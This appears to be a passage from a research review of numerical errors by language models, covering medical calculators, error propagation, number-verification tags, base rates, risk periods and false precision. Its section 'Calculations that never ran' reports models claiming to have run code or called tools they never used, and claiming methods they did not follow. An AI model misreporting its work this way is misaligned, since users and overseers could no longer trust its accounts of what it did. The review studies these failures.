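The choice of formula matters even more in medicine. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, used 940 cases from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a value such as kidney filtration rate. The usual marking scheme accepts any final answer within 5% of the correct value. When Wang and colleagues also checked the formula, inputs and arithmetic, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

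They then built MedRaC, which looks up the relevant formula in a library, gives it to the model and runs the Python program that the model writes. The table shows how many errors of each kind Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, made with written reasoning, with code alone and with the full system. One answer can contain several errors.

| Kind of error | Written reasoning | Code alone | Formula library and code |
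|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 74 |
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 776 | 170 |
| Missing input | 308 | 430 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 416 | 237 |
| Misread clinical meaning | 305 | 318 | 223 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 83 |
| Rounding | 11 | 17 | 22 |

MedRaC cut arithmetic errors by 83%, and code alone achieved most of that reduction. But code alone left the number of formula errors almost unchanged, since a program with the wrong formula still runs. The model also took more wrong values from the notes than before. In a separate test, removing code from the system lowered accuracy from 65% to 53%, while removing the formula library lowered it to 26%.

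Some arithmetic errors remained after Python took over. The category includes terms that the model left out or entered twice, which Python can't correct. The counts are approximate because a language model classified the errors, and its labels for arithmetic agreed with medical experts' labels only 74% of the time.

Rounding errors doubled, although from a very low level. Wang and colleagues attribute this to strict marking. An answer with one decimal place had to be within 0.05 of the correct value, and an answer with two or more had to be within 0.005. They therefore held each answer to its implied interval, up to two decimals. Programs tend to print more decimals than people write by hand, so their answers would more often have to meet the narrower margin.

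Larger and newer models choose formulas better, but not perfectly. Ran and colleagues took problems that models could solve and changed one condition so that the standard method no longer applied. Among nine model configurations, the weakest failed 36% of the altered versions of problems it had solved, and the strongest failed 3%. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave the exact wrong value that the researchers had predicted the standard method would produce. In data analysis, the choice of population or period is a similar weak point.

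### Calculations that never ran

Models sometimes report the result of a calculation that never took place. The chat logs in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* include at least four conversations in which the model presented made-up output as the result of running code. Some users challenged false claims of this general kind, but others did not.

Gurram measured how often this happens with tools in general. Across thirteen models, the share of runs in which a model reported tool results without having called a tool ranged from 0% (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) to 42.5% (Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B). These are minimum estimates, since the method missed about a third of the cases that other language models flagged. However, much of the problem was due to the harness, which allowed a model to write a tool request and a final answer in one go, then kept the answer and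 ignored the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which commercial models called no tool. One of the open models, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-calling method.

Those tools were simulated, and none was a calculator. In a small follow-up, Gurram gave four OpenAI models real tools, including a calculator and a Python interpreter. The models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 11.6% of 320 runs. This measure is looser because it can include honest answers from memory.

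The best evidence on newer models comes from Ran and colleagues, who searched models' answers to their atmospheric problems for claims to have run code. They confirmed ten false claims. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a pair of specialised models, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none in frontier models, but they searched for particular wording, so they could have missed claims phrased in other ways.

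Frontier models did misreport *which* calculation they had done. One problem asked how a plume of pollution spreads on an overcast night and specified the Turner coefficients. GPT-5.5 with reasoning stated that it had used them, but its calculation used the Briggs coefficients. An examiner who read only the explanation would have thought that the model had followed the instructions. Only 2 of 48 attempts at this problem, across 16 configurations, succeeded.

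The same gap can appear when a model adds without a tool. When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used a quite different method internally. Anthropic's plain-language summary of their work also describes Claude claiming to have calculated the cosine of a large number, which it could not do. The researchers found no trace of a calculation. A model produces a description of its method the same way it produces any other text, so the description is weak evidence of what happened. A log of the program and its output is much better evidence.

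### Exact arithmetic on inexact inputs

Suppose a library service estimates that it made 1.2 million loans last year, give or take 10%, and has 37,000 active members, give or take 5%. Someone asks a model for the number of loans per member. The model picks the right formula, runs the division and copies the output, 32.432432, correctly.

The code is correct, but the answer is far too precise. To see how many digits the inputs support, one needs to work out how their errors carry through the division. For a result $f$ that depends on inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ with small, independent errors $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, the standard approximation is

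$$\sigma_f^2 \approx \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\right)^2\sigma_1^2 + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right)^2\sigma_2^2 + \cdots$$

Each derivative measures how much the result moves when that input moves a little. For a ratio $q = a/b$, the derivatives are $1/b$ and $-a/b^2$. Dividing both sides by $q^2$ leaves a simple rule about relative errors:

$$\frac{\sigma_q}{q} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\sigma_a}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_b}{b}\right)^2} = \sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.112$$

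The ratio is therefore uncertain by about 11%, or 3.6 loans, so the data support a range of about 29 to 36. If the two margins are 95% intervals, this range is approximately a 95% interval too. Stating the ratio as 32.432432 implies an interval a millionth of a loan wide, when the supported range is about seven loans wide. A fair answer would be "About 32, probably between 29 and 36."

Independence matters here. Suppose that both estimates come from the same branch records, so that when one is too high the other is too. Then the errors partly cancel. With a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the rule becomes

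$$\left(\frac{\sigma_q}{q}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\sigma_a}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_b}{b}\right)^2 - 2\rho\,\frac{\sigma_a}{a}\,\frac{\sigma_b}{b}$$

If the errors always move together ($\rho = 1$), the uncertainty shrinks to 5%, giving a range of about 31 to 34. If they always move in opposite directions ($\rho = -1$), it grows to 15%, for a range of about 28 to 37. Even one decimal place would be too precise in all of these cases.

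Subtraction can greatly increase relative error. If loans rose from 1.15 million to 1.20 million and each figure has an independent error of 5%, the increase is 50,000 with an error of about 83,000, so the data don't show whether loans went up. A program would print only 50000, which a reader could take as evidence that they did.

A program can handle all this if the model includes the errors in it. It could apply the formula, or draw thousands of random values for each input, divide each pair and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Random sampling also works when the errors are too large for the formula's approximation. But both methods require the size of the errors, and many sources give only a bare "1.2 million". Then the number of significant figures in the source is a rough guide to how many the result should have.

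### Matching a displayed figure to a record

The last step, copying, can also go wrong, because a model may retrieve the right number and display another. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, mentions a test in which a model was given an altered drug dose and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. He proposes a check after the model has written its answer and before the user sees it.

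Each record the model retrieves contains an identifier, what was measured, the place, the time, the value and the unit. The developer tells the model to put every number it takes from the data inside a tag that contains the record's identifier. The display software then looks up the record and compares its value with the number in the tag. It marks the number as verified if they match and shows a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark. Because the software adds the marks, the model can't produce one by writing "verified" in its answer.

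What counts as a match depends on a policy that the developer or the data provider chooses. With $v$ for the displayed value and $v^*$ for the value in the record, the four options are:

| Policy | Condition for a match |
|---|---|
| Exact | $v = v^*$ |
| Rounding to $d$ decimals | $v$ and $v^*$ are equal after rounding both to $d$ decimals |
| Alias | $v$ equals $v^*$ after allowing for a unit word such as "thousand" |
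| Tolerance | $v$ is within a set margin of $v^*$, and the text includes a word such as "about" |

In Solatorio's example, the World Bank's record for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and under the exact policy the software flagged it with a warning. No statistical office can measure growth to fourteen decimals, so the model's answer reflected the precision of the measurement better than the record did. An exact policy makes sense for a drug dose, but for an economic estimate it would push developers towards displaying false precision, which the software would then mark as approved.

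The rounding policy has the opposite weakness. As the paper defines it, the policy rounds both numbers before comparing them, so it can approve wrong digits. If it allows rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.38% and a recorded 5.69% both become 6, and the software verifies 6.38%. A stricter rule would round only the record and require the displayed number to equal the result. The tolerance policy is the most useful for matching precision to evidence because it makes the word "about" a condition of approval. With a margin of 10%, "6%" would pass only if written as "about 6%".

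Tags have an advantage over searching the data for each number. Gurram tested a safeguard that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs. It withheld 62 answers by GPT-4o-mini, but without the safeguard the model had got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, by a crude measure of correctness. Part of the trouble was that list numbering and parts of dates triggered the safeguard.

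Solatorio proves that the software never verifies a number that fails the chosen policy. The guarantee covers only copying, so a verified number can still be false if the record is false. The system doesn't yet cover calculated values, so it could check the 1.2 million loans and the 37,000 members but not the 32.432432. It also depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio reports that early experiments went reasonably well but gives no figures, and leaves the question of how readers interpret the marks to future work.

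The comparison also doesn't cover the sentence around the number. If a model writes about growth in 2024 but tags the record for 2023, the software checks the displayed value against the 2023 record and marks it as verified. A reader who trusts the mark would miss the wrong year, though they could spot it by opening the details behind the mark.

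## Base rates, denominators and time periods

A model can divide and copy the result correctly but still mislead the reader, because the result isn't the number the reader asked for. The model may have left out a base rate, or used the wrong denominator or time period.

### One positive test, several percentages

Suppose that 1% of the women who attend breast cancer screening have the disease (the base rate, or prevalence). The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of the women without it (its specificity). A woman who tests positive then has about a 7.5% chance of having cancer. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* and note that people, including doctors, often give the sensitivity, 80%, as the answer instead.

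Bayes' rule gives this figure by combining the base rate with the evidence from the test. With $D$ for having the disease and $+$ for a positive result,

$$P(D \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D) + P(+ \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.008}{0.107} \approx 0.075$$

The calculation is easier to follow as a count. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 990 don't. The test is positive for 8 of the 10, but also for 99 of the 990. So 107 women get a positive result, and only 8 of them have cancer. The same 1,000 women yield several other percentages, all of them correct:

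| Count | Percentage | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | How many women with cancer test positive? |
| 8 of 107 | 7.5% | How many women who test positive have cancer? |
| 99 of 990 | 10% | How many women without cancer test positive? |
| 99 of 107 | 92.5% | How many positive results are false alarms? |
| 891 of 893 | 99.8% | How many women who test negative are free of cancer? |

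Someone who answers "80%" has the right numerator, the 8 women with cancer and a positive result, but divides it by the 10 women with cancer instead of the 107 with a positive result. Readers can make a similar mistake with the phrase "a 10% false positive rate", which sounds as if 10% of positive results are false, when in this group 92.5% are.

The answer also depends on why the woman had the test. Among women who see a doctor about a lump, perhaps 30% have cancer, and the same positive result would then mean a 77% chance of cancer. A model can't give the woman a useful figure without information about which group she belongs to.

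Even "7.5%" is too exact if the inputs are round numbers. A prevalence of "1%" could mean 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the answer between 4% and 11%.

### From one year to ten

Suppose that a disease strikes 2% of healthy people each year. Multiplying by ten gives a ten-year risk of 20%, but this keeps applying the 2% to people who are already ill. Of 1,000 people, 20 fall ill in the first year, leaving 980 at risk in the second, and 2% of 980 is 19.6. After ten years, about 183 have fallen ill. In general, someone with a chance $p$ each year escapes for $n$ years with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the cumulative risk (the chance that the event happens at least once) is

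$$1-(1-p)^n = 1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.183$$

The gap between the two methods grows with the period. Over 50 years, multiplication gives 100% and the formula gives 64%. For a risk of 0.1% a year, the methods give almost the same result over ten years, 1% and 0.996%.

Division fails in the same way. A 30% risk over ten years corresponds to about 3.5% a year, because

$$1-(1-0.30)^{1/10} \approx 0.035$$

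An annual risk of 3% would produce only 26% over ten years.

The 20% is correct as the expected number of events per 100 households, if the event can happen more than once, as a burglary can. With a 2% risk each year, 100 households should expect 20 burglaries in ten years. Some households will have two, so only about 18 will have at least one.

Rounding matters more than compounding in this example. An annual risk of "2%" could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, which puts the ten-year risk between 14% and 22%. A model that reports 18.3% has used the right method but given too many digits. "About 20%" would be a fair answer, although a model that got it by multiplying 2% by 10 would be badly wrong if it used the same method for 50 years.

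The formula assumes a constant risk that is the same for everyone. Cancer risk, for one, rises steeply with age. *Cancer Risk Messages* (2018) gives the chance of developing cancer within a five-year age band in Australia in 2010 as 0.06% at ages 10 to 14, 1.13% at 40 to 44 and 9.95% at 70 to 74. The cumulative risk over a lifetime was 53%. Spreading this evenly over 85 years would give everyone a risk of about 4.4% per five years, which is about 70 times too high for the children and less than half the figure for people in their early seventies. When the risk changes from year to year, the correct method is to multiply each year's own chance of escape:

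$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

An average can also hide large differences between people of the same age. *Probabilistic Modelling of Multiple Long-Term Condition Onset Times* (2024) sorts patients into clusters by the order and timing of their illnesses. The lifetime risk of COPD, a chronic lung disease, was about 70% in one cluster and about 20% in two others. One of those two reached 20% between ages 30 and 63, and the other between 50 and 75.

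Differences between people also affect the cumulative figure. If half the population has a 4% annual risk and the other half has none, the average risk in the first year is 2%, but the ten-year risk is 16.8%, compared with 18.3% if everyone had a 2% annual risk. It is lower because people at high risk fall ill earlier, which reduces the average risk among those who remain.

People can also die of something else first. The Australian message that "1 in 2" people get cancer assumes that cancer is the only cause of death, and *Cancer Risk Messages* therefore calls it an overstatement. *Methods to derive uncertainty intervals for lifetime risks for lung cancer* (2024) allows for other deaths by weighting the disease's death rate at each age, $r(t)$, by the chance of living to that age, $S(t)$:

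$$\text{lifetime risk} = \int_0^\infty r(t)\,S(t)\,dt$$

Suppose that each year a disease strikes 2% of healthy people and another 5% of them die of other causes. A healthy person's chance of getting the disease within ten years is then 14.7%, compared with 18.3% if nobody died of other causes.

The risk of a false alarm over repeated tests also depends on whether the results are independent. If each mammogram has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a healthy woman has a 65% chance of at least one in ten screenings. If false alarms tend to happen to the same women, fewer women will have one. White and Algeri (2022), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, used data from 116 studies to estimate the lifetime chance of at least one false positive for people who follow US screening guidelines for eleven diseases. They estimated it at 85.5% for a baseline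 group of women and 38.9% for a baseline group of men. A leaflet could truthfully quote either the small risk per test or the large risk per lifetime.

### Relative risk, percentage points and person-years

A comparison between two risks needs a base rate too. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) compares bankruptcies over one year among people with melanoma, a skin cancer, and similar people without it. The relative risk is the risk with melanoma divided by the risk without it, and the risk difference is the first risk minus the second. Together, these figures determine both risks, since the risk without melanoma equals the risk difference divided by (relative risk − 1).

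| Age | Risk without melanoma | Risk with melanoma | Relative risk | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | 0.38% | 0.83% | 2.16 | 0.446 points |
| 80 to 89 | 0.045% | 0.14% | 3.11 | 0.095 points |

Melanoma is associated with about 45 extra bankruptcies per 10,000 younger patients and about 10 per 10,000 older ones, although the relative increase in risk is larger in the older group. The statement "Melanoma triples the risk of bankruptcy in old age" is true, but it would alarm a reader who doesn't know that the risk without melanoma is less than 1 in 2,000.

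The "points" in the last column are percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. A rise from 2% to 3% is one percentage point, or 50%. If someone writes that a 20% risk "rose by 10%", the new risk could be 22% or 30%.

Researchers also blur the distinction between per cent and percentage points. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts meant to reduce biases in language models and reported that, for one family of biases, the effect on accuracy was "-4.4%". They define the effect as the difference between two accuracies, so the drop was 4.4 percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 50%, a drop of 4.4 points would leave 45.6%, while a drop of 4.4 per cent would leave 47.8%. If a model repeated the figure as written in a summary, the summary would be ambiguous in the same way.

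Comparing groups that researchers followed for different lengths of time requires a denominator that includes time, such as person-years. A person-year is one person followed for one year. Suppose clinic A follows 100 patients for one year and 5 have a stroke, while clinic B follows 100 patients for five years and 15 have one. B has three times as many strokes per patient, but its patients also had about five times as long in which to have one. If we count each patient's time only until their first stroke, A has about 97 person-years and B about 460. That makes about 5 strokes per 100 person-years at A and about 3 at B.

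A rate per person-year is not a probability, and it can even exceed 1. If patients with some disease survive for six months on average, the death rate is about two per person-year. *Cancer model with moving extinction threshold reproduces real cancer data* (2025) draws this distinction for cancer. The incidence rate is the rate per head at which cancer develops at a given age, while the cumulative risk is the probability that it develops by that age. For a constant rate $r$ over $t$ years, the conversion is

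$$\text{cumulative risk} = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Clinic B's rate of 0.032 over five years gives 15%, which matches the 15 patients in 100.

### When the problem supplies the base rate

Textbook versions of these problems state every number the model needs, and recent models usually solve them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new scenarios and gave each one base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. One test detected 90% of true cases and gave false alarms in 10% of the others, so the correct probabilities of a true case after a positive result were 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. The models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, could not use tools.

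Jhang measured how far the answers were from the correct ones and how strongly they responded to the base rate. The second measure uses Bayes' rule in another form. With $b$ for the base rate, $h$ for the share of true cases that the test detects, $f$ for the share of false alarms and $P$ for the answer,

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \ln\frac{h}{f}$$

Plotting the left side against the first term on the right gives a line with a slope of 1 if the model follows the rule, and a slope of 0 if it answers "90%" regardless of the base rate. A model could also respond correctly to the base rate but misjudge the test, which would shift the line up or down without changing its slope, so Jhang also looked at the error.

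The newer models came close to the correct answers, leaving little room for improvement in an early screening round. The form of the request still mattered. In later experiments, a short written calculation brought the error close to its minimum. Asking a model for several estimates with a weight for each, rather than without weights, raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

Older models may have been less reliable, but the study by Huang and colleagues doesn't settle this. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on problems with a detail that might distort the model's judgment. The detail shifted answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average. But these results combine base-rate problems with problems about anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number), sunk costs and a preference for the status quo, so the effect of base rates alone is unclear. This combined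 group of biases is also the one for which the corrective prompts lowered accuracy.

Readers may struggle to check the explanation for an answer even when the answer is right. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) describes research in which children aged about 9 to 12 could not solve base-rate problems stated in percentages. They did much better with counts, and the oldest then did as well as adults did with percentages.

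Araya gave reasoning models a children's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat says it isn't, but the cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when the card is elsewhere. In 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat falsely denies it in 18 of those. In the other 10, the cat truthfully denies it in 9. Since 18 of the 27 denials are false, the card is probably next to the cat. The models did not count cases like this on their own, and did so only inconsistently when Araya told them to. The test used a single puzzle and models from early 2025. A user of a newer model can ask for the answer "out of 1,000 people".

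### When the model has to supply the base rate

Few patients state the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity when they ask about a test result. They are more likely to write "My mammogram came back positive. How worried should I be?" Before calculating an answer, the model has to recognize that it needs a base rate, choose the right population and find a figure for it. Success on textbook problems shows only that a model can do the calculation.

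Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave models no figures and asked them to estimate each one. Their first study collected 420 responses each from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old models by now. They told the model that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked for the chance that the man is the doctor. They then said that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Applying Bayes' rule to these estimates gives the answer the model should have reached after hearing about the surgery.

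Before learning who had operated, the models' median base rate for the man being the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. Both moved in the right direction when they learned who had operated. But in at least 99% of responses, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which under Bayes' rule makes the answer 100% whatever the base rate. Claude answered 100% in all 210 responses when it had to estimate the shares first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

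The exact zero is false precision with large consequences. Suppose that 40% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, and that the woman had a 33% chance of being the doctor. Learning that she performed surgery raises that chance to 95%. If 0% of nurses perform surgery instead of 1%, the chance rises to 100%, and no later evidence can lower it. The people who answered the same questions in an earlier study tended to allow that some nurses perform surgery.

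The "hypocrisy" in the title comes from a second study. The models first did a similar exercise about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about Person X, who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On seven-point scales for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, people gave Person X median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's medians were all 2 and Claude's were all 1. Vitali and Banaji consider this inconsistent, because the models had themselves just used base rates for men and women.

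The charge is only partly fair. The models' answers in the first study put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, and the man and the woman are equally likely to be one. Person X is then wrong, and a low rating for accuracy is consistent with the models' figures. Low ratings for intelligence and fairness are harder to justify. A pilot study supports the charge better. In it, the models' answers condemned the same kind of claim about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, even though many people who carve a pig or pour concrete don't do it for a living.

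Open clinical questions are closer to what users ask. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models patient details from four medical settings and asked for the probability of a diagnosis, without stating how common the condition was. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to choose an action for the same patient. If the stated probability captured everything the model had inferred about the diagnosis, also knowing its choice of action wouldn't help predict whether the patient had the condition. It did help, though only slightly for the strongest models.

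This test measures consistency, so it can't detect a neglected base rate. A model that ignores prevalence and overstates every patient's risk could pass, as long as its actions follow from the overstated figures. To detect the neglect, evaluators would need to compare the stated probabilities with how often such patients actually have the condition.

No study appears to focus on whether models confuse annual with cumulative risk. A fairly simple one could use two sets of questions of equal size. The first would state an annual risk and ask for the ten-year figure, which mainly tests whether the model can apply the formula. The second would give the model a table of annual rates and a user who asks "What is my risk?" without naming a period. Jhang's results suggest that current models would do well on the first set, but they provide little evidence about the second.

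### Wrong populations in data analysis

When a model analyses a dataset, the denominator often depends on a definition from earlier in the conversation. Suppose an analyst defines active users as those with at least 10 sessions. Of the 400 users who qualify, 120 (30%) renewed their subscriptions. The analyst then raises the cutoff to 20 sessions, which leaves 150 users, of whom 75 (50%) renewed. If the analyst next asks for the renewal rate among active users and the model answers 30%, its code ran without error and its division is correct, but it used the wrong group.

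*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long conversations of this kind. Its 68 tasks contain 2,225 requests and are based on public analyses of real datasets. A request may set up a definition, change it permanently, change it for a single question or return to an earlier version. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% correctly on average, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 43.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.56%. Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a conversation than in the first. Across the models, accuracy was 44% on requests that set up a definition and 22% on requests that returned to an earlier one.

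Not all of these failures are denominator errors, but the guide that Xu and colleagues used to classify mistakes describes such errors in detail. In one example, the model calculates a percentile over all players when the question concerns only one side. Other errors involve the unit of analysis, such as counting a racehorse's starts instead of horses, editions instead of book titles, or orders instead of restaurants. The choice of unit can change a result greatly. If a stable's 5 horses make 50 starts between them, and 2 of the horses suffer one injury each, injuries occur in 4% of starts and affect 40% of horses.

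The guide classes a wrong population as a reasoning error if the model misunderstood which group a measure covers, and as an error in tracking the analysis if the model used an outdated version of the group. Both categories also include other mistakes, so the classification can't be used to find the total number of wrong denominators.

Errors specific to long conversations made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. The most common kind was an answer that was wrong only because an earlier result was wrong, so one wrong group can make many later figures wrong. An answer with several parts failed if any required part was wrong.

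### Health information for ordinary users

Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, tested how much the user's wording affects whether a model gives the right kinds of numbers. Their two studies covered breast and prostate cancer screening. They used three models that were free to the public in mid-2024 and are now far out of date: gpt-3.5-turbo (through ChatGPT's developer interface), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral's mistral-large-2402.

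In the first study, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. They identified six things a person needs to know when deciding about a test: the possible benefits and harms, what a stated probability refers to, the size of the benefit, the size of the harm, the quality of the evidence and the meaning of a positive result. For each one, they wrote prompts at three levels of knowledge. For the benefit, for example, they asked for the test's advantage in the least informed prompt, a probability in the next and an absolute effect in the most informed. For a positive result, they first asked what it means, then asked for the positive predictive value (the 7.5% in the mammogram example), and in the most informed prompt they supplied inputs for the calculation.

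The researchers used 18 prompts for each of the two tests, mammography and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. They ran each prompt 20 times on each model, which produced 2,160 answers. Raters scored each answer on two scales without knowing which model or prompt had produced it. MAPPinfo is a broad checklist for health information that covers authorship, conflicts of interest, references and graphics as well as numbers for benefits and harms. ebmNucleus concentrates on what people need for the decision, such as an explanation of what each probability refers to. For full marks on a test result, an answer had to give the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease.

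Better-informed prompts led to higher scores on both scales. After allowing for the other factors, the level of the prompt accounted for 19% of the variation in MAPPinfo scores and 75% in ebmNucleus scores. So a user who knew which number to ask for was much more likely to get useful information. But even with the best-informed prompts, the ChatGPT model and Gemini scored less than half of the maximum, and Mistral's model scored only somewhat higher.

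In the second study, in October 2024, 300 British adults wrote their own prompts. Each participant chose one of the two cancers and could send up to four prompts to one of the three models. They sent three on average, with a median length of seven words. In the control group, which received only standard instructions, the answers scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus.

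The other group also saw a short reminder, called the OARS rule, that they needed to know their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely ("steady") these were to happen. Their prompts averaged 8.2 words, against 7.3 without the reminder, and their answers scored higher on both scales with all three models. Rebitschek and colleagues call the improvement moderate. The reminder accounted for about 5% of the variation in MAPPinfo scores and 4% in ebmNucleus scores, and the answers still fell short of the standards for health information. However, a developer could easily build such a short reminder into a chatbot.

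An answer loses points on these scales for leaving something out, and some of the points on MAPPinfo are for things like suitable graphics, so the scores of 17% and 13% don't mean that 83% or 87% of the numbers in the answers were wrong. The scores were also lower because the researchers asked participants to find out about cancer screening in general, while 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus depended on information about a specific test. Agreement between the first two raters was often modest, and a third rater settled the disputes.

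In the control group, participants with more education and more experience with language models got better answers on ebmNucleus, while those who used the models more often for health information got worse ones.

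## Why precise numbers are believed

People who ask a chatbot about cancer screening can rarely check the figures it gives, so they have to judge them by other signs, such as how precise the numbers are.

### Digits as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments, published in 2014 and summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In one, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some with two decimal places (20.85 miles) and some in whole numbers (21 miles). They judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident. In the other, volunteers guessed what products cost, as on the television show *The Price Is Right*, and could use suggestions from an audience. They preferred advisers who suggested prices like $63 to those who suggested prices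 like $60. The summary does not give the size of either effect.

This preference makes sense if people who give exact answers are right more often. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, checked whether they are. Forty adults in Adelaide read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that didn't end in zero. After a two-minute break, they answered questions about 20 of the facts and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Since no true answer ended in zero, someone who wrote 4,800 was probably rounding. Of the 800 answers, 410 ended in zero, compared with about 80 expected if the final digits were random.

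For each participant, Welsh and colleagues calculated how closely precision (fewer zeros at the end), confidence and accuracy were correlated. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.42 for precision and confidence, 0.27 for confidence and accuracy, and 0.22 for precision and accuracy. So precision was only a weak guide to whether people were right, though a fair guide to how sure they felt. Among people who varied their precision, it still correlated with accuracy at 0.18 after controlling for stated confidence, so it added some information to the confidence ratings. In a pilot study with 36 students and much harder questions, precision and accuracy correlated at 0.51.

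Seven participants never rounded their answers. They were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that they typed meaningless final digits when they didn't know the answer. The group was small, but the difference in accuracy was very large. Someone who heard only one answer from one of these participants could have thought they remembered the figure when they were guessing.

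An exact answer can also mislead even when it is closer to the truth. Welsh and colleagues give the height of Mount Everest as 8,844 metres and imagine two people estimating it. One says 9 kilometres, which sounds like a rough figure and is correct as one. The other says 8,925 metres, which is closer, but a listener would take it to be right to the metre when it is off by 81 metres.

### What a model's digits are worth

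A language model may resemble the seven people who never rounded. To see why this matters, suppose that someone remembers half of the answers to a quiz and guesses the rest, and gives an exact figure for 80% of the remembered answers and 20% of the guesses. With $K$ for a remembered answer and $D$ for an exact figure, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an exact figure comes from memory:

$$\frac{P(K \mid D)}{P(\text{not } K \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid K)}{P(D \mid \text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 4$$

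If the odds are 4 to 1 that an exact answer is known rather than guessed, the probability that it is known is 80%, so the listener is right to give exact answers more weight. Now suppose a model knows half its answers and guesses the rest, and gives exact figures for 95% of each. The probability that it knows an exact answer is still 50%, so the listener learns nothing from the precision. If the model gives exact figures for only 85% of its guesses, that probability rises to just 53%.

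People usually round numbers for brevity or out of caution, and these reasons hardly apply to a model. An extra digit adds at most one token, and a wrong digit causes the model no embarrassment. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same researcher, each exact to the day, which is consistent with this, although these are only three answers from one old model to one question.

The digits may also carry some information, because models learn from text in which people's digits track their knowledge to some extent, and they could pick up that habit. Researchers could test this with Welsh and colleagues' method by asking a model questions that have known numerical answers, leaving it free to round, and comparing the number of final zeros with the size of the error. A correlation of about 0.2 would match that of the people in Adelaide. The questions would have to range from easy to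 very obscure, because a model that could answer all of them exactly would have no reason to round.

### When decimals lower belief

Extra digits do not always make a number more believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, asked 3,422 US adults to imagine that they were using a website to estimate their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. After some questions about risk factors, the site showed each person a randomly assigned figure. This was 2%, a slightly higher number (2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%) or a slightly lower one (1.9%, 1.87% or 1.867%).

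Participants found the whole number the most believable. The share who gave it one of the top two ratings on a six-point scale was 7% to 10% higher than for the other figures (the paper presumably means percentage points). But the average ratings hardly differed, and the number of decimals accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings. Decimals also made the risk feel slightly larger.

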